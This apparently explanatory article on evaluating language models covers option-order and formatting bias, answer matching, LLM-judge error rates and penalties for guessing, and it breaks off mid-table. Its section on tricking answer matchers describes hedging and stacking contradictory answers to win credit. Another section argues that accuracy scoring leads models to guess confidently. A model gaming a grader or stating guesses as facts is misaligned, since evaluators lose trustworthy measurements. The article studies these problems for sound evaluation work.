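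This helps explain results for stronger models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, in which a position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. On video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that the bias was smaller in the most advanced models but still present.

The length of the options also matters. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen either the correct option or one distractor in MMLU questions without adding hints. For example, "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". In a separate test, they turned each question into two statements, one true and one false, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25% on that test, the same as on four-option questions.

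| Model | Original MMLU | Correct option longer | One distractor longer | Two true-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

Of these four models, GPT-4o ranked first when a distractor was longer and third when the correct option was longer. It also ranked third on the true-or-false statements, although it was level with Qwen2.5 72B on the original items. Many of its correct choices evidently depended on the other options being shown.

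The length results may overstate the problem. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the longer options, so those options could contain subtle hints, although a manual check of 100 items found a problem in only one. The tested models also answered without reasoning first, and all date from 2024.

The formatting of the options can change how models rank. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, asked seven models questions about images and presented the options in 48 formats, which differed only in the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after them and the separators between options. They cancelled out the effect of order by rotating the options. Rankings still changed often, and on one dataset LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first between two formats.

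Part of the cause is how models split text into tokens. Some models treat an opening bracket and the letter after it as one token, so the prompt never contains the separate "A" token that the model has to give as its answer. Several models were less accurate when the option letters followed an opening bracket.

The format also affected larger and newer models. On one dataset, GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across the 48 formats, although it beat the smaller GPT-5.2-nano in all of them. A four-point range could easily change the order of two leading models, though it can't reverse a ten-point lead.

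### Requiring consistent answers

One fix is to give credit for an item only if the model picks the correct answer in every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that always answers A then scores 0% instead of 25%, and a random guesser scores (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 60%, compared with 70% under ordinary marking.

The stricter score requires four times as many runs, and it also penalises randomness unrelated to option order. If a model has a 90% chance of getting an item right independently on each run, it will get all four rotations right only 66% of the time. The two scores can't differ by much for accurate models. By the same reasoning as before, a model that averages 95% over four rotations must get at least 80% of the items right in all of them.

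Consistency doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Ok and colleagues tried a related method that shows each item's options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and picks the option with the highest product. This reduced the share of model pairs whose ranking changed from 15.4% to 10.6% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of items on which models gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. A consistent answer can also come from a shortcut such as recognising the correct legal wording, which GPT-5.6 did about equally often in every position.

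Asking for the same fact in several formats is a harder test than multiple choice alone, because the model must also judge and produce answers. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They wrote three versions of each item in each format, and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two right. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved only 12.1% of the test items in all four formats. Training on all the formats raised this to 19.6%, while training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy.

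Some of those failures may come from errors in the rewriting. Human annotators judged that 91.7% of a sample of the rewritten questions kept the original answer, so an item with 12 versions could easily include one that didn't. The rule that two of three versions are enough reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Having a shortcut and using it

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it sees it. To test whether models do, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built pairs of questions with the same two options but different answers. In one pair, "the sun" is the correct answer to one question and "the rain" to the other. A model that looks only at the options will make the same choice both times, so it will get exactly one question in each pair right and score 50%.

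They collected 820 such questions from six datasets of everyday and scientific knowledge and tested 12 models. The rankings on the original and paired questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the prompt, so only about four or three of the 66 pairs of models changed order. If some models had relied on shortcuts much more than others, they would have dropped in the ranking.

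This is good evidence that shortcuts didn't determine the ranking of those models. Shortcuts could still have raised their scores, because a ranking can stay the same if every model gains a similar amount. The models were also much weaker than the ones that did best on Ovcharov's exam, so the experiment would need to be repeated with current models.

Answering correctly from the options alone can also take some skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options of items from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. In some, the models used shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones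 or tried to work out the missing question.

When a model guessed the question from the choices alone and then picked the correct option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it picked a wrong option. Shallow clues were also more common when it picked a wrong option. The written explanations may not reflect how the models chose, and the models may have seen some items in training. Even so, a high choices-only score alone isn't enough to conclude that a benchmark is broken.

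The explanations can help repair individual items. One item asks which of these could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. The revised item works better because all its options belong to the same category.

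### When recognition is the task

Some tasks require a model to compare options and pick one. For example, a search system may use a model to choose the best of ten retrieved documents, and a developer may use one to pick the better of two draft answers.

Such uses seem to be a minority. Balepur and colleagues, who argue for reforming multiple-choice tests, estimated from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that at most 7.2% of requests asked for an evaluation or comparison. For the other requests, a multiple-choice score can only be indirect evidence. For example, DeepSeek V3 picked the correct option on one MMLU-Pro item but answered incorrectly when given only the question. Chandak and colleagues also found that multiple-choice grading agreed poorly with human grading of models' written answers.

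When a model will be used to recognize right answers, the distractors should resemble the wrong answers it will have to reject. For example, a model that will choose between drafts from other language models should be tested with distractors that contain the mistakes those models make. If the wrong options are easy to spot by their length or style, the score will overstate how well the model can choose between drafts that look equally good.

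## How answers written without options are graded

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't give it a list of options. To test a model under the same conditions, an evaluator can show it only the question and let it write an answer. Written answers are harder to grade than letter choices because the same answer can take several forms. A model that solves 8x³ + 8x = 145 could correctly write "2.5", "5/2" or "two and a half".

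Chandak and colleagues describe grading as a problem of set membership. The grader has to decide whether the model's answer belongs to the set of correct answers to the question. Usually nobody can list the whole set, because there are so many ways to word the same answer. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem by showing one correct answer alongside several incorrect ones, but then the model only has to pick it out.

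### Six ways to grade

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| String match | A reference answer | Correct answers in other words |
| Symbolic checking | A reference number or formula | Answers in ordinary prose |
| LLM judge | Only the question and the model's answer | Questions the judge can't answer itself |
| Answer matching | A reference answer and a language model | Wrong or incomplete references |
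| Rubric | A list of criteria and a grader to apply them | Criteria that take judgement |
| Execution | Test cases and a way to run the answer | Anything that isn't a program |

String matching takes little computation but can reject correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested it in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* on 141 short answers to factual questions. Human annotators had judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Under that rule, "It was not Paris" would pass if the reference were "Paris".

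Symbolic checking uses software that treats both answers as mathematics, so it can tell that 5/2 equals 2.5.

An LLM judge gets the question and the model's answer and has to work out whether the answer is correct. In answer matching, the grading model also gets a reference answer and only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier, since a grader can tell that 5/2 matches 2.5 without solving the cubic equation in the question. But for some tasks, direct checking is easier. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can look for a loop, whereas a matcher would have only one of the many correct networks to compare the answer with.

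A rubric suits longer answers because it splits the grade into separate criteria. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared marks from language models and teaching assistants on a software-design exercise. The models' marks were 97.5% accurate on whether a design included simple elements such as a "User" class, but accuracy fell as low as 55.1% on elements with several linked relationships. Writing style can also affect marks. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B consistently gave lower marks than people did to essays written in informal or non-native language.

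Grading by execution means running a program on test cases, so any program that works gets the mark, however it is written. A program can still pass with a bug that no test case triggers.

### Answer matching on mathematics problems

Chandak and colleagues compared grading methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose it because symbolic checking can grade the answers reliably, and they measured how well other methods reproduced those marks.

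Plain agreement can make a bad grader look good. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the true marks 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both graders marked answers correct at random, at the average of their two rates. If one grader marks a share p correct and the other a share q, then m = (p + q)/2 and:

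Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

For the grader that marks everything correct, m is 0.85, Pₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18, where perfect agreement would give a π of 1. Kappa differs from π only in using each grader's own rate to calculate chance agreement. For a fixed level of agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' rates move apart, which is why Chandak and colleagues preferred π.

They graded answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

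| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as an LLM judge | 0.72 |
| True-or-false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring of the options | 0.07 |

A tiny model that had the reference answer graded far better than a model almost 400 times its size that didn't. Asking the tested model for a verdict on each option gave nearly the right total, about 50% compared with 52% from answer matching. But at those totals, an agreement score (π) of 0.43 means more than a quarter of the individual marks were wrong.

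In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the item right with options and wrong without them. The low figure for multiple choice therefore reflects the different abilities the two formats measure, not misread letters. The comparison also puts multiple choice at a disadvantage to matching. A matcher grades the same reply as the symbolic checker, while multiple choice requires the model to answer again, and some answers would change between attempts anyway.

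### Answer matching on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

Symbolic checking can't grade most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers marked answers by hand. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers first used DeepSeek-V3 to rate whether each question made sense without its options, and kept about 5,500 of the 12,000. They sampled 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, which produced 792 answers.

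Both annotators compared the answers with the reference answers, using web search and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. Questions stayed in the set only if both annotators approved them on both points, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

On these questions, the best matchers agreed with a human annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. LLM judges did worse, and multiple choice did worst. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. The comparison slightly favours matchers, because the annotators also graded by comparing answers with the reference. When the reference is wrong, a judge that accepts a correct answer is counted as mistaken.

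Without options, accuracy on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, and the best scored about 60%. Guessing can explain only part of this drop, because with four options it adds 10 points to the score of a model that can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. The rest probably comes from other help that options give, such as letting a model rule out a result that isn't listed. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% is weak evidence of how current models would score.

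Rankings also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, perhaps because their developers optimised them for chat. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but with only 126 questions, the 95% confidence interval at 60% accuracy is almost 9 points either way. Switching between three matchers caused no significant changes in the rankings.

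Testing 17 models with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, and using Llama 4 Scout cost less. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and every model wrote longer replies when given options. In one MMLU-Pro item, the task is to find the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B counted only the gas and answered 2.89 J/K. When given the options, it did the same calculation, didn't find its result in the list, and picked the closest number, 3.2.

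### Questions that don't survive without options

A free-text version of MMLU-Pro is a different test, because many of the original questions cannot be answered properly without their options. The automatic filter removed more than half of the benchmark, and the annotators then rejected 38% of the sample. GPQA Diamond lost 36% of its questions. The remaining questions were mostly in science and mathematics, where answers are more often unique, while the number in law, psychology and history fell sharply.

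This makes it risky to compare a model's usual MMLU-Pro score with its free-text score. Suppose a model gets 90% of science questions and 60% of the others right in either format. If the share of science questions rises from 50% to 80%, its overall accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged. An evaluator could weight the categories by their original shares, but some might then have too few questions. Law makes up 9% of MMLU-Pro, so if only ten law questions were left, each would count for 0.9 percentage points of the overall score.

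Liu and colleagues also filtered their questions, keeping one only if at least three of four language models agreed that it had a unique answer, didn't depend on its options and was suitable for automatic grading. For fill-in-the-blank and open questions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared the answer with the reference, and the majority decided the grade. On a sample of 200 responses, the automatic grades matched the human majority 95.33% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 91.90% of the time.

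### Missing and outdated references

Answer matching is less accurate when the reference list is incomplete. Feng and colleagues collected 998 answers that five older systems had given to trivia and search questions, and had annotators fact-check 400 of them without seeing the references. A pass-or-fail matcher rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Some references were out of date, and others left out valid alternatives.

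The contrast with the human study by Chandak and colleagues is mostly due to the questions. Chandak and colleagues had removed those with several correct answers, and their annotators treated the reference answer as correct. Both results hold, but the near-human agreement applies only to questions with one settled answer.

Feng and colleagues propose a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and otherwise checks it against Wikipedia passages. It retrieves the passages using only the question, so the answer can't affect which passages it finds. FactForm rejected about 8% of correct answers, far fewer than the matcher did, but accepted about 7% of wrong ones. The choice between the two graders depends on which error matters more to the evaluator.

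### How much the reference matters for a strong grader

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested whether a more capable grader, Claude Opus 5.5, could grade answers without a reference. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

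| What Claude saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Documents and query results the system had retrieved | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |

In the second row, the reported accuracy is almost exactly right even though Claude rejected a third of the correct answers. Those rejections lowered the score by 6.8 points, but the wrong answers Claude accepted raised it by 7.1, so someone who checked only the total would think Claude had graded well.

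The judging errors also differed between systems. Without a reference, Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that could query the database of devices, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched text. This raised the database system's reported accuracy to 66.4%, when its true accuracy was 52.6%. Qwen3-14B was a much worse judge. It gave the top rank to a system with no access to documents, which had the lowest true accuracy, 4.2%.

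These questions are unusually hard to judge because an answer can depend on hundreds of records that the judge never sees. Claude's verdicts without a reference were little better than chance on comparisons between materials and trends over time. A judge would need the reference less on questions it could answer itself.

### Can a model trick the matcher?

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get credit by writing vague answers or several answers at once. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tried three simple tricks on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They had two models write much longer answers, put a likely correct answer before a contradictory one, or hedge when unsure.

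The tricks lowered the average score in nearly every case, but this doesn't necessarily show that the matchers detected them. The models told to hedge were also told that they didn't need to be accurate, so many of their answers were probably marked wrong because they no longer contained the right information. For example, when the question was how wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen, the ordinary answer was that they were one-ninth as long. The hedged answer was that they were typically shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, without giving the factor.

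Pass-or-fail marking was harder to game than marking on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of questions for any pair of model and matcher. With the 0-to-1 scale, hedging raised the mark on 13% to 49% of questions, but that count includes even tiny increases.

The choice of matcher sometimes mattered more than the trick. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest matcher, gave far higher scores than the others on GPQA Diamond and sometimes passed every answer in a group. Moving answers to a different question can expose a matcher like this, because it would accept most of them. In *SanSi* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had moved and accepted all 9,144 that were identical to a reference. A matcher that passes both checks could still make mistakes on harder cases.

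Khatore and colleagues didn't test attacks optimised against a particular matcher. Such attacks are a greater risk if developers train models to score well with that matcher. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

### Benchmarks written for short answers

Evaluators can write questions that need no options instead of converting multiple-choice items. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wrote factual questions that each have a single, indisputable answer for SimpleQA, the benchmark presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

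Even these answers need detailed grading rules. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed responses that the grader labeled differently on repeated runs. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. The old instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so 8,333 was wrong. Under the new reference, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

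Under the new rules, a response that mentions several candidates gets credit only if it gives the correct one as its final answer. If it gives no final answer, the grader should label it "not attempted". *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version, found that the original grader also gave this label to irrelevant or garbled answers that it should have marked incorrect.

Free-text benchmarks also report accuracy, so they have the same problems with weights and categories. Almost a third of SimpleQA's questions asked for a date, and 119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics and answer types, keeping 1,000 of the 4,326 questions. They also favoured questions that leading models had missed, so the score measures accuracy on a deliberately hard selection, not on facts in general.

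Small categories are also a problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, reports accuracy in eight subject areas. In its early results on text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini beat DeepSeek-R1 overall by 13.4% to 8.5%, but DeepSeek-R1 led in engineering by 14.5% to 6.5%. The engineering scores are all multiples of 1/62, so the category probably has 62 questions, which would make the lead nine correct answers to four. Even if DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly all four questions that o3-mini did, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06.

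Reference answers can be wrong here too. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research lab FutureHouse that about 30% of the original exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

### When the grader is stricter in one subject

Free-text grading adds a source of error that multiple choice mostly avoids. A grader may be stricter in one category than another, perhaps because history answers vary more in wording than chemistry answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how grading errors affect a score. If the true accuracy is θ, and the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share s of wrong ones, then on average:

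reported accuracy = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)s

Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right in both chemistry and history. The grader accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 2% of the correct ones in chemistry and 10% in history. The reported accuracies are:

chemistry: 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4%

history: 0.80 × 0.90 = 72.0%

The 6.4-point gap comes entirely from the grader, and testing the model on more questions won't shrink it. If the grader also accepted 5% of wrong answers in both subjects, both scores would rise by one point and the gap would stay the same. The gap is the model's accuracy θ times the 8-point difference in rejection rates, so it would be 3.2 points for a model with 40% accuracy and 7.6 points for one with 95%.

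The same grader can also give different scores to two models that are equally good overall. Suppose model X gets 90% in chemistry and 70% in history, and model Y gets the reverse. Both have a true macro average of 80%. The reported averages are 75.6% for X and 74.8% for Y, because the grader rejects a larger share of correct answers in history, Y's stronger subject.

Checking the grader on a mixed sample may not reveal that it is less accurate in one subject. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a person reviewed 100 marks that a language model had given on AA-Omniscience, a free-response test of factual knowledge, and agreed with 97. That is good overall, but all three errors could be in the same subject.

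Error rates can differ much more than in the invented case. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges assess models' reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key or the model's final letter choice. The table shows the errors Gemma 4 31B made when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
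| Biology | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| Mathematics | 8.1% | 24.8% |
| Law | 15.0% | 36.3% |
| Engineering | 48.8% | 8.5% |

Some of these may not be real errors. Fiedler counted an answer as correct if its letter matched the key, so a judge that rejected a correct letter because the reasoning was bad was marked wrong. A matcher with a reference answer would probably also vary less by subject, but there is no similar breakdown for one here. Other graders do vary by topic, though. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), DeepSeek's grades for students' answers averaged 1.16 points lower than instructors' grades on software architecture and 0.32 points higher on Spring Boot, a programming framework.

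If an evaluator knows the error rates, the formula can be reversed:

θ = (reported accuracy − s) / (1 − r − s)

In the history example, 0.72 / 0.90 gives the true 80%. To estimate r and s, people have to grade some of the answers that the model grades. In an example from Lee and colleagues with r = 10% and s = 30%, getting a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human-graded answers, however many the model grades. Doing that separately for each of MMLU-Pro's 14 categories would take about 2,800 human-graded answers.

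The evaluator may also need to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each tested model. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Qwen scored 12.7 points higher. When Fiedler corrected both scores using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, Qwen's false lead grew to 33 points, because the judge rejected far more of Gemma's correct answers than of Qwen's.

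## Why accuracy rewards guessing and how other scores treat it

Whether a model picks a letter or writes its own answer, ordinary accuracy gives it zero for a wrong answer and zero for saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Accuracy gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention.
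2. At least one possible answer has some chance of being correct.
3. So some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining.
4. Developers train and select models for high accuracy.
5. So models learn to guess when they don't know.

The third step follows from the first two by arithmetic. On a four-option item, a model with no knowledge of the answer scores 0.25 on average by picking a random letter and 0 by abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but its expected score is still higher than that of abstaining. The last two steps are claims about how companies build models, so they need evidence.

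*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much guessing can matter. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
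| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. The original gap therefore came from o4-mini guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

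### How leading benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that featured on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real chat requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

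The survey covers the main score of each benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, and the correct option for many questions in BBQ, the social-bias test, is that the answer can't be determined. Since 2025, Artificial Analysis's main index has added AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so at least one well-known ranking now gives developers a reason to discourage guessing.

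### Does the scoring rule explain the behaviour?

The clearest evidence that penalizing wrong answers can reduce guessing comes from training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. When wrong answers and abstentions both scored zero, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. When wrong answers scored minus one, it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its errors fell below 2%.

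But developers don't necessarily use a benchmark score as a training reward. They also care about what customers think, and a company can release a model that does worse on accuracy because it guesses less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, considers a similar objection, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all made their models better at abstaining without any change to the main benchmarks. Ravikumar replies that this training has only narrowed the gap, and cites a study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average covers only two pairs of models. It's reasonable to think accuracy scores slow progress, but there is little evidence that progress requires new scores.

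People guess on tests and abstain elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues think models don't make this distinction, because developers evaluate them mainly with exams that penalise uncertainty, which leaves them permanently in "test-taking" mode. GPT-5-mini again doesn't fit this explanation well. A single instruction cut its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, so it evidently could switch between abstaining and guessing.

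Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model trained to imitate text will make errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Scoring rules are meant to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors, not where they first come from. Greater knowledge won't remove all of them either, because some questions are unanswerable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

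### Penalties for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if:

p > L / (1 + L)

An evaluator who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set the penalty at:

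L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%, but the 2026 paper has the correct figure. The last column of the table shows the expected score for an answer given with 60% confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
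| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

Ordinary accuracy is the first row.

Penalties are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues mention several exams that deduct marks for wrong answers or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the US SAT and GRE. The traditional deduction on an item with m options is 1/(m − 1). A blind guess is right with probability 1/m, so its expected score is:

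1/m − ((m − 1)/m) × 1/(m − 1) = 0

With four options, the deduction is a third of a point and the threshold is (1/3) / (4/3), or 25%, which is the chance level. A test-taker who can rule out one option has a 1-in-3 chance of guessing correctly among the rest, and can expect to gain 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point by guessing. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but the rule still rewards some answers that are more likely wrong than right. For a model that answers every item, the score equals chance-corrected accuracy.

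Larger penalties make mistakes in the answer key more expensive. If a share e of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer and always gives it scores:

(1 − e) − eL = 1 − e(1 + L)

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 0.98 under ordinary accuracy, 0.92 with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, and 0.80 with a penalty of 9. A benchmark therefore needs a more accurate key before it can use a high confidence threshold, which carries a larger penalty.

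Multiple-choice tests also need a way to abstain, which MMLU's original code doesn't offer.

### Coverage, calibration error and the Brier score

Evaluators can also leave out the penalty and report separately how often a model answers and how good its answers are. If a model gets C items right and E wrong out of N, and abstains on the rest:

coverage = (C + E) / N

accuracy on attempted items = C / (C + E)

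Multiplying coverage by accuracy on attempted items gives ordinary accuracy, C / N. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage together with "selective risk", which is one minus the accuracy on attempted items.

Two further measures need the model's confidence in each answer, a number between 0 and 1. For calibration error, the evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

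Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose models A and B take a ten-item test. A answers all ten items and gets six right. B answers seven, gets six right and declines three. Both models report 90% confidence in every answer they give.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy on attempted items | 60% | 86% |
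| Calibration error | 30 points | 4 points |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Mean score with a penalty of 3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

A's Brier score, for example, is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. The two models look alike only in the accuracy row.

B's last figures cover only the items it chose to answer. If B had to answer the other three, gave 30% confidence for each and got one right, its accuracy would rise to 70% and its Brier score to 0.15. Ravikumar warns against comparing calibration between models with different coverage because a model that answers only when it is sure will usually look better.

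Calibration error has other weaknesses. It depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, and it doesn't measure how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that always answers wrongly with 0% reported confidence and so has a calibration error of zero.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. If A gave every answer a confidence of 60%, its calibration error would be zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24. To reach a Brier score of zero, A would need to give 100% confidence to its six correct answers and 0% to the other four.

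### AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience reports a "hallucination rate" alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

It would be easy to read this as saying that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. But the denominator is only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

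hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply the rate by one minus the accuracy. Take two invented models:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Accuracy on attempted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
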